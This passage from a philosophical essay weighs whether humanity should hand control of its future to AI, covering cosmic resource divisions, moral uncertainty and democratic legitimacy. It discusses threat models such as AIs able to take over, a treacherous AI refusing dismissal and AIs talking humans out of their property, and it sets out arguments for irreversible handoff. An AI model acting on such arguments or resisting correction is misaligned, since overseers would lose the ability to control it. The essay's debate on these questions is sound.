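The human figure is so high because advanced technology would make even a small share enormous. If the reachable universe is what is being shared, 0.01 per cent of its 20 billion galaxies is two million galaxies. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it makes sense to lower the chances of both A and B to make C more likely. Their reasons include guarding against moral error, respecting the variety of moral views, and practical politics. A total utilitarian would need a reason of this kind, because with 10³⁰ good lives at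 stake, moving from B to C could mean up to 10²⁶ fewer of them.

The 90 per cent figure is a rough judgement of how much humans would like policy C, based mainly on how wealthy they would be. The three policies specify who gets the resources but not who governs. Humans could be extremely rich under policy C while an AI made all their main decisions, so anyone who cares about self-determination also has to ask that humans control their share.

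*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* raises another problem. Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals who gain unusually much from resources, but one of their reasons for expecting such beings is that digital minds will be very numerous. The difference between individual gains and numbers matters to anyone who limits how far small claims add up, because a mind that would gain a thousand times as much as a human has a much stronger claim than any one of a thousand ordinary minds.

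Shulman and Bostrom think the hard part is making the division last. If digital minds had equal votes, their majority could take the human share. An equal basic income for everyone would run out of money or fall below what a human needs to live. One solution they suggest is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect the human share.

They recognise that it may be wrong to manufacture voters' consent in this way, just as many people would object to engineering a child's wishes before birth. They reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to preserve. A digital mind might also have no hidden wishes that conflict with the engineered ones. This makes the practice less cruel, but it doesn't make those minds self-governing. Humans would keep their self-determination by creating a much larger population whose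 most important political opinion humans had chosen in advance.

### Trading the stars

If both sides want a division, nobody has to impose it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would then get a future almost as good as possible by its own standards, even if one group were much smaller.

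*Stratified Utopia*, an essay about arrangements like this one, includes a simple model. One side values nearby resources a hundred times as much as distant ones, and the other side has the opposite preference. If x is the share of nearby resources that goes to the second side, and y its share of distant resources, the first side gets

100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

and the second gets x + 100y. If they split everything equally, each gets 50.5. If the first side takes everything nearby and the second takes everything distant, each gets 100. A standard theory of bargaining, due to John Nash, picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and here it picks this one.

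The trade works because each side gives up things it values little. MacAskill and Moorhouse think gains are much less likely if both sides want as many resources as possible and don't care where or when they get them. Two such groups might still agree on something they both value, such as a society whose members are blissful and wise. But if each side has a very specific view of the best use of a galaxy, neither gains much from a compromise.

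Many more people may come to have unlimited wants. Someone with every comfort might still want a galaxy full of copies of herself, or more galaxies than her neighbour has. A bargain may therefore be easier to reach today, when people might settle for enough to live well. Once they have that, they may hold out for galaxies.

Threats are another danger. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can extort resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat huge numbers of animals. If bad things matter more than good ones, carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value even if it used only a small fraction of the resources. Bargains can also fail if power is so concentrated that nobody represents some moral views, or if a majority bans something that a minority values highly.

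Even people with compatible values may use their shares badly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner values a galaxy filled with copies of herself at 100, and every galaxy of happy civilisations at 1, no matter who owns it. She does better by making copies, whatever the others do, so everyone makes copies and gets 100. If they had all agreed to create happy civilisations instead, each would have got a million. So dividing up the distant galaxies doesn't guarantee that they will be used in the way that produces the most value.

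*Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of a lasting division of this kind at about 5 per cent. The figure is the product of four very rough guesses: a 75 per cent chance that resources go to whoever values them most, 50 per cent that both kinds of values have comparable influence, 45 per cent that their holders still want different resources, and 30 per cent that the arrangement lasts. The last and lowest guess concerns the same problem that worries Shulman and Bostrom.

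### Is governing one region enough?

Humans confined to the solar system could still choose their own laws, customs and leaders. Lacking control of the Andromeda galaxy doesn't deprive humanity of self-government today, so if joint authorship is what matters, they could have about as much of it as before.

Humanity doesn't control Andromeda now, but neither does anyone else, and humanity could still reach it. What to do with the resources it can reach is one of the main decisions about its future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts humanity as permanently disempowered if it lives comfortably but has only a tiny share of the cosmos. A fixed supply of matter can support only so much computation, which would limit how far people could enhance their minds. The fixed supply would also limit how long they could survive after the stars burn out. A civilisation that wanted to keep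 growing would run into these limits, though one that wanted only to live well for a few million years might never notice them.

The border would restrict humans long before that. AI systems would presumably have to stop people from settling outside their region or building a rival AI that could attack the rest of the universe. The AI systems would then have a veto over some of humanity's most important choices about technology. The United States recognises Native American nations as governments with authority over their own land, but Congress can limit their powers, and few people would call that full self-determination.

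Humans would also depend on the AI systems to respect the border. *On owning galaxies* argues that property rights would not protect people from a far more intelligent AI, which could get them to sign everything away in some legally binding way. Several AIs might respect one another's property because they would lose too much by fighting, but they would have no such reason to respect the property of humans who couldn't fight back. A reliably benevolent AI wouldn't take humans' property, but on Pettit's view, its power to do so is enough to make them unfree. Dividing the universe's resources therefore barely weakens his objection to AI rule.

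Some versions of the proposal take away more of people's control over their future than they need to. *Stratified Utopia* proposes "firewalls" to stop information about the outer regions from reaching people in the inner ones, partly so that each region keeps its own character. People in the inner regions might write their local laws, but they could hardly share in the most important decision about their world, how to divide the universe, because they would not know that others had made it.

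Dividing time instead of space would be worse. If humans governed everything for a million years and AI systems governed it afterwards, humanity's self-determination would end on a fixed date. *Stratified Utopia* rejects this option for the related reason that people care about their distant descendants and places they hold sacred, even if they don't want to own more galaxies.

### Who may divide the universe?

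Someone has to decide where the border goes, and nobody now has the authority to give away another galaxy. If a company and its AI drew the border alone, humans would govern their region only because someone more powerful had allowed it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a single country or company could use a temporary technological lead to grab unowned resources in the solar system. Whoever did that could settle the division before anyone else had a say.

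An agreement among everyone alive today would be much more legitimate, but it would still face the earlier difficulties about majorities and future people. Future people have a particular complaint, because a permanent division gives away resources that their ancestors never used.

One could leave the decision to wise AIs. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario about how the arrival of advanced AI might go well, one of its writers favours using philosophically competent AIs to solve nearly all such problems, but agrees that making AIs that competent may be very difficult. Even if it worked, humanity would have let AIs determine which choices are left to it.

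The scenario's epilogue gives people tradable claims to space, and the rich end up with far more of it. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* compares this to Russian privatisation after the Soviet Union collapsed, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few people controlled the companies. The essay proposes banning people from selling their share of space and allocating only the first 1,000 light-years now, leaving each further shell of 1,000 light-years to a future competition or civic process.

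Dividing space in stages is probably the best answer to future people's complaint. It keeps more decisions open and lets people correct mistakes from one round before the next begins. But it delays some of the benefit that AI direction was supposed to bring, and humans would have to stay powerful enough for their later decisions to take effect.

### Caring about what happens elsewhere

The trade depends on people caring mostly about what happens near them, and many do. But someone who thinks torture is terrible will object to it in another galaxy too. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that people would object if distant AIs used their resources in ghastly ways. He also mentions a harder case, in which the most valuable use of space is to create a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Most people might be horrified by that, even if the AIs were right that it was best.

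Human control sacrifices little value only if it is limited to humanity's own share of the universe. Humans could also ask for a veto over distant projects. A benevolent AI would lose nothing by accepting a veto on torture chambers, but a veto on huge populations with barely good lives could eliminate nearly all potential value by totalist standards, as Bentham's Bulldog's comparison with critical-level theories suggests.

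### Suffering inside the border

Beings inside the human region may need protection from human government. Bentham's Bulldog admits that his compromise would allow serious moral errors nearby, but thinks this is worth it for good values to govern most of the universe. The compromise may be worthwhile in total, but that gives its victims no reason to accept it. If the human share under policy C contained 10²⁶ beings, and one in a billion had a life of terrible suffering, there would be 10¹⁷ miserable lives.

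The division could include a ban on creating extraordinarily bad lives. Shulman and Bostrom think humanity can flourish without such lives, and that any compromise should include measures to prevent them, even if humans have to give something up. A ban would leave people free to make nearly all their own decisions, but enforcing it would be more intrusive. Any large computer could contain suffering digital minds, so outside inspectors would need access to every one. A right to leave the region would help digital minds that could ask to leave, but not animals or minds whose owners kept them from communicating.

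### Which kinds of self-determination survive?

| Why self-determination matters | Does a division preserve it? |
|---|---|
| It is a fixed good for humanity as a whole | Yes, if governing one region is enough |
| It is good only for people alive at the handoff | Mostly, if they care chiefly about their own region |
| It is a constant good for each member | Only for members who govern themselves, which may exclude nearly everyone outside |
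| It lets people jointly author their laws | Yes for local laws, but not for what happens elsewhere |
| It frees people from another's power | No, if outside AIs could overrun the region |
| Nobody may take control without consent | Yes, if the people who have control agree to the division |
| Full control has lexical priority over welfare | No, because humanity gives up control of some resources |

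If humanity deciding its own future is a constant good for each member, the break-even welfare gap is p/w for any population, so it is the same for the solar system as for the most distant galaxy. Humanity should then keep everything or hand over everything, rather than divide resources, unless the actual welfare gap is larger in some places than in others.

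## How should one choose while unsure about the values and the facts?

Whether humanity should keep every resource within reach, hand them all over or divide them depends on why self-determination matters, which few people can be certain about. Someone might be fairly sure that welfare has a low ceiling, for example, but admit that it may have none. She also doesn't know whether an AI would govern better than people do.

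### Betting on moral theories

The best-known way to handle moral uncertainty is to treat it like uncertainty about facts and maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a moral theory is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. As with expected value, one averages across the possibilities, here weighting each theory by one's credence in it (how probable one thinks it is).

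Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes a person who could lie to avoid a trivial awkward moment. She has one-third credence in Kant's ethics, on which honesty scores 10 and lying −100, and two-thirds credence in utilitarianism, on which honesty scores 1 and lying 2. The expected score is 4 for honesty and −32 for lying, so she should tell the truth, even though she thinks lying is probably right. That seems sensible, because she loses very little if utilitarianism is correct. But the calculation assumes that both theories' scores belong on one scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, who defend this version of the method, think many theories share such a scale, and Baker grants the assumption for the sake of argument.

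The method's answer about a handoff is much harder to accept. Suppose a person has 99 per cent credence in a theory on which welfare has a low ceiling and self-determination is worth 10¹⁰ good lives. She has 1 per cent credence in a linear theory, on which every life counts in full and self-determination has no value. With 10³⁰ beings and a welfare gap of 0.1, the linear theory favours the AI-directed future by 10²⁹ good lives. Handing over control then has an expected advantage of 0.01 × 10²⁹, or 10²⁷, good lives, and keeping it has one of 0.99 × 10¹⁰, or just under 10¹⁰. According to the method, she should therefore hand over control, even though she is 99 per cent sure that humanity should keep it. She should keep control only if her credence in the linear theory is below about 10⁻¹⁹.

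So a ceiling on welfare protects self-determination only for people who are practically certain that the ceiling exists. For everyone else, astronomical stakes still swamp the value of self-determination. Baker calls this kind of result fanatical, because the enormous stakes under one theory determine the choice even though the person choosing almost entirely rejects that theory.

Supporters of self-determination can make the same move. Baker discusses "amplifications" of a theory, which agree with it about every case, and for the same reasons, but hold that everything matters k times as much. Suppose the decision-maker moves 1 per cent of her credence from the procedural theory to a version amplified by 10²⁰. Keeping control then has an expected advantage of about 10²⁸, ten times that of handing over. A supporter of the linear theory can respond by amplifying that theory too. Baker argues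 that nobody can know such amplifications to be false, since they agree with the original theories about every case that could test them. One could give less credence to versions with a larger k, but the verdict depends on how quickly credence should fall as k grows, which is hard to say.

A theory that gives self-determination lexical priority can dominate the other two theories. If its supporters express that priority as infinite choiceworthiness, even a one-in-a-trillion credence in it outweighs any finite number of lives. But someone choosing between the options might also have a tiny credence in a theory on which preventing suffering is infinitely important, and think that an AI would prevent more of it. Each option then has some chance of being infinitely good and some of being infinitely bad, so neither has a defined expected value. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord admit that this problem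 "simply breaks" their method if nobody solves it. She could choose the option with the better chance of an infinite gain, but her decision would then depend on a tiny difference between her credences in two theories she finds incredible.

### Can one avoid fanaticism?

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord expect that the best solution to fanaticism about facts will also work for moral theories. Baker doubts this. People can ignore the mugger in the philosophers' story, who promises astronomical rewards for a wallet, because they know he is lying, but they don't know that the linear theory is false. Giving small probabilities less weight doesn't help much. If someone with 1 per cent credence in the linear theory squared each probability, that credence would count as only 0.01 per cent, and handing over control would still score 10²⁵ against about 10¹⁰ for the alternative.

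Baker takes bounded utility more seriously. Under this proposal, one converts choiceworthiness into utility, which rises more and more slowly towards a maximum, and then maximises expected utility. In the 99-to-1 example, she would keep control if the maximum were below about a trillion good lives, because 1 per cent of a trillion is 10¹⁰. A bound on utility differs from a ceiling on welfare because it expresses her attitude to risk and applies to every theory at once.

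However, such a low maximum also hides differences that ought to matter. In one of Baker's examples, a person has 49 per cent credence in a theory with 100,000 units at stake and 51 per cent credence in a theory with 10,000. If utility can't exceed 100, the stakes under both theories are close to the maximum, so she follows the second, which is slightly more likely. Most people would say she should follow the first, which is almost as likely to be true and has ten times as much at stake. Baker adds that anyone uncertain about morality should also be uncertain whether to be averse to risk. If they shouldn't be, the stakes are again enormous, and they need a reason to disregard that possibility.

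One could instead rescale the theories so that higher stakes don't give a theory more influence. For theories that lack a common scale, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord favour stretching or shrinking each theory's scores until they all have the same variance. With only two options, the better option under each theory then leads by the same amount. Keeping control wins by 99 to 1, and it would win by the same margin if the linear theory had ten lives at stake instead of 10²⁹.

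This is also the problem with rescaling. Baker imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding views about helping the poor and in Dudeism, a religion that is modelled on a film character and mainly teaches people to take it easy. After rescaling, Dudeism influences her life as much as Singer's views do. Similarly, a person 51 per cent sure of the procedural theory would keep humans in control even if, according to the rival theory, an AI would prevent 10²¹ lives of terrible suffering.

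Other approaches don't calculate expected choiceworthiness. Under "My Favourite Theory", one follows the theory one finds most probable, which again ignores the stakes, even when the credences are 51 and 49 per cent. In a moral parliament, each theory has imaginary delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and they debate and bargain over what to do. With 99 procedural delegates and one linear delegate, the parliament would vote down a complete handoff. But the linear delegate could offer to support the others on every matter close to home in exchange for the distant galaxies, which matter much less to the others. A parliament would therefore tend to produce divisions of the universe like those that Shulman and Bostrom propose, and would face the same problem of making them last.

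Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a parliament, but for the case in which there are no objective moral truths. He wants the AIs in charge to act as though it were instructing them, with seats in proportion to the views people would hold after ideal reflection. In his example, half the seats go to totalists, 30 per cent to people with person-affecting views, and 20 per cent to critical-level theorists. None of these parties represents people who care about who decides. If one did, and its views carried any weight, the parliament might vote to return some decisions to humans.

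I think the parliament handles the 99-to-1 case best, since one improbable theory can't control the whole decision, but its stakes still affect what its delegate bargains for. But Baker is right that expected choiceworthiness has no good way to be sensitive to stakes without also being fanatical. Someone choosing a rule must therefore decide how far high stakes should override her convictions, which is much of what she was unsure about.

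### Judging an AI by standards people may lack

Even someone who accepts the linear theory needs to know whether the welfare gap is positive, since the same arithmetic favours human control if AI direction would make lives worse. This is hard to find out, because the people judging an AI's values may not have good enough values themselves.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests practical tests, such as asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, and letting AIs run a company before they run anything larger. Once people were confident in the AIs' ability, they could ask them whether objective moral truths exist. In an interview for Forethought's podcast, he and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether anyone could recognise an AI that was superhuman at philosophy, since it is hard to evaluate work above one's own level. If an AI reached a moral conclusion that horrified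 everyone, people would have trouble telling whether it had understood something they hadn't or had made a mistake.

Evidence that an AI is honest and obedient doesn't show that it should make the decisions. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes handing off trust, which means putting AIs in a position to take over if they wanted to, from handing off decisions. He compares handing off decisions to a charity choosing a chief executive. A candidate might always tell the board the truth and obey its orders, yet have different values or a greater appetite for risk, and lead the charity in a direction the board never wanted.

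The earlier gamble, a 60 per cent chance of raising welfare by a tenth against a 40 per cent chance of lowering it by a fifth, had an expected loss of 2 × 10²⁸ good lives. People could instead test the AI first and hand over control only if it passes. If good AIs pass nine times in ten and bad ones pass one time in ten, this policy has an expected gain of 4.6 × 10²⁸ good lives. If people lack the standards to spot bad values, so that bad AIs pass seven times in ten instead, it has an expected loss of 2 × 10²⁷, and people would do better never to hand over control. Waiting is therefore valuable only if people learn to tell good AIs from bad ones.

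### The price of waiting

Bostrom concluded in *Astronomical Waste* that safety matters far more than speed, even for people who add up welfare across the cosmos. Every year of delay leaves stars burning with nobody to use their light, but galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can affect last for years or decades. He estimated that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

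The arithmetic is simple. If resources remain usable for T years and produce value at a steady rate, a delay of D years loses a fraction D/T of the total. An added risk r of losing everything loses a fraction r in expectation. The two are equal when

D = rT.

If T is a billion years and r is 1 per cent, D is ten million years. A century's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in ten million.

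Delaying a handoff can lose even less than this, because humans go on living, and perhaps settling space, in the meantime. If the welfare gap is 0.1, a century of human rule loses about a tenth of a century's welfare. Barnett's concern for the people whom faster medical progress could save is a reason to use AI in medicine quickly, but that doesn't require letting AI govern.

### When waiting is dangerous

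Bostrom's comparison favours delay only when delay makes things safer. Suppose that each year of human rule carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a permanent disaster that a good AI would have prevented. Over fifty years, this adds up to almost 5 per cent. If waiting lowers the chance of a disastrous handoff by five percentage points in all, the risk of waiting cancels that benefit after about fifty years, rather than Bostrom's ten million.

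Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if technology advances very rapidly, some threats may require decisions faster than any human can make them. He points out that human control can become irreversible too, since people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. Kokotajlo suggests that trusting AIs might be the least bad option if an AI arms race were about to turn into a world war.

A handoff could itself be a way to gain time. The post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) suggests that AIs with good values might slow technological progress within weeks of taking over, because they would find its pace frightening. Human leaders may have been just as frightened and still failed to slow it, but AIs might negotiate better and trust one another more easily, perhaps because they could inspect each other's code. One reader replied that today's AI systems can't interpret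 their own workings any better than people can interpret their own neurons, so nobody should assume such inspection is possible.

Kokotajlo expects most of those in charge of powerful AI to hand off trust too early and decisions too late. For a while, AIs might be able to take over the world if they wanted to, while humans still insisted on approving every decision and mostly got in the way. People would then have the risks of a handoff without the benefits. If he is right, keeping a human in the loop is less cautious than it appears, and anyone who wants to wait safely has to limit what AIs are able to do as well as what they are allowed to decide.

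### Could humans take control back?

An alternative to waiting is to hand over control early but let people take it back, which Bentham's Bulldog thinks should ideally happen through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. He and Moorhouse also discussed the opposite idea in an interview, that humanity should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. One argument for making the handoff irreversible is that if an AI stopped humans from mistreating digital minds, the people who wanted to take back control might be the ones who had profited from the mistreatment.

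The AIs might also return control of their own accord. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* gives four reasons why:

- They might decide that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, for example because too few people had agreed to it.
- They might have achieved a limited goal, such as ending an emergency.
- They might need greater abilities to go any further, and be unable to make themselves trustworthy at that level.
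- They might discover that their own values were wrong, yet be honest enough to say so.

The post concludes that people shouldn't dismantle their decision-making institutions while AIs are in charge. A reader objected that this isn't enough, because an institution can formally survive while its members forget how to do the work. Someone who only reviews an AI's proposals gets no practice at devising plans or carrying them out under pressure, and her reviews may still sound competent long after she has lost the ability to do either. The better the AI performs, the more wasteful it seems to keep people in training. This problem is serious and worsens with time, since a generation that has never governed would have to take over from one of the best governments in history.

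A right to dismiss the AI also depends on the AI's cooperation once people have handed off trust. It protects them against an honest AI whose values turn out to be mistaken, but does little against a treacherous one, which would refuse to be dismissed. Reversibility therefore adds most when people have already addressed the risk of treachery and are unsure only about values.

This is a strong case for moving slowly, but it defends human control only as a means. On this view, people should keep control because they may be wrong about the AI and will want to correct the mistake. Once they had good enough evidence that an AI was wiser, the same reasoning would support handing control to it, and further delay for the sake of self-determination would be a waste. The reasoning would also support rule by a small council of experts over democracy if the council were better at keeping options open.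 Someone who values self-determination for its own sake can welcome the delay, but she needs another argument for keeping humans in control once the evidence favours the AI.

### Does the conflict arise in practice?

If keeping options open serves the distant future best, democracy and concern for that future may hardly conflict. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) defend a view close to this in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*. They discuss institutional longtermism, on which people judging an institution should often give significant weight to its very long-term effects. They acknowledge a powerful argument that this view weakens democracy. John Halstead holds that, on nearly all major theories of democracy, its intrinsic value gives way when the moral stakes are very high. If the stakes are always astronomical, everyone ends up agreeing with Arneson that only results matter.

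But Schmidt and Barrett think someone who cares only about results still has good reason to support democracy. Free societies are less likely to lock in contested values, and they may be better at experimenting and correcting mistakes. Authoritarian governments have a poor record on the environment. Schmidt and Barrett know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy. Democracy may also suit very hard questions, because if experts know little more than anyone else about the far future, a large and varied group may judge better than a few experts.

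Nearly all this evidence compares human governments with one another. The failings of dictators are weak evidence about a benevolent AI, which wouldn't need to enrich its friends or hide its mistakes. The argument about experts also depends on nobody being much better than the rest, and the case for a handoff assumes that AIs would be. Schmidt and Barrett's evidence therefore supports democracy over rule by a company or politician that seizes power with AI's help, but not over rule by the AI that Bentham's Bulldog has in mind.

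Schmidt and Barrett find a starker conflict with legitimacy, the right to rule. On common theories, a government has this right because people consent to it, because it follows fair democratic procedures, or because it can justify its laws to all reasonable citizens. Ross Mittiga argues that governments may legitimately use exceptional powers in an emergency, and that climate change may be one. Longtermists could make the same argument about the whole future, but Schmidt and Barrett expect most theorists to deny that a state can make itself legitimate by doing enough good. If a company cited the welfare of 10³⁰ beings as its emergency, that emergency would last as long as the stars, and Schmidt and Barrett warn that a permanent state of emergency would increase the risk of totalitarian rule.

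Tyler John thinks governments also need to be legitimate in the eyes of people who haven't been born. Ludvig Beckman replies that present governments don't rule future people, who can repeal any law they inherit. Even if Beckman is right about ordinary laws, his reply wouldn't apply to an irreversible handoff, because later generations couldn't repeal it.

Gregory and Maheshwari reject the attempt at reconciliation in a response posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argue that institutions designed for the far future would need five features: nobody could abolish them, nobody could reverse their decisions, experts would run them, voters couldn't pressure them, and future people's interests would prevail over those of the living. But democracy requires officials to seek renewed authority regularly and to answer to the people they govern. It also lets later majorities change course and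 leaves the future open. Gregory and Maheshwari imagine replacing these democratic features one at a time until the system is no longer a democracy, even if it still holds elections. In one example, citizens in 2025 make their rules on AI safety changeable only by a 90 per cent majority, and citizens in 2075 who disagree remain bound by them. Gregory and Maheshwari insist that "you can have one or the other, but not both", though they allow that sacrificing democracy might be worth it.

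A reader of their post objected that a longtermist might want the five features but doesn't need them. He argued that a policy a bare majority could repeal would still do some good, and that a government could devote a tenth of its resources to the distant future and leave the rest to ordinary politics. He also thought longtermists should want to leave important decisions to future people, who will probably know more. I find this convincing about most policies. Gregory and Maheshwari assume that someone who takes the far future seriously will want to make her decisions irreversible. But someone who is unsure of her values has strong reason not to.

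Their argument is much stronger when applied to a permanent handoff, which would have all five features. Nobody could dismiss the AI or overrule it, and it would rule because of its superior judgement, for the benefit of beings who mostly didn't exist yet. The argument also creates a problem for some defenders of self-determination. To make sure that no majority ever gave control away for good, a constitution would have to forbid it, and that ban would itself bind later majorities. This seems a reasonable exception, because it takes away one choice to protect all the others. Voters could still appoint an AI for ten years at a time, with its authority lapsing unless they renewed it, as long as enough of them still knew how to manage without it.
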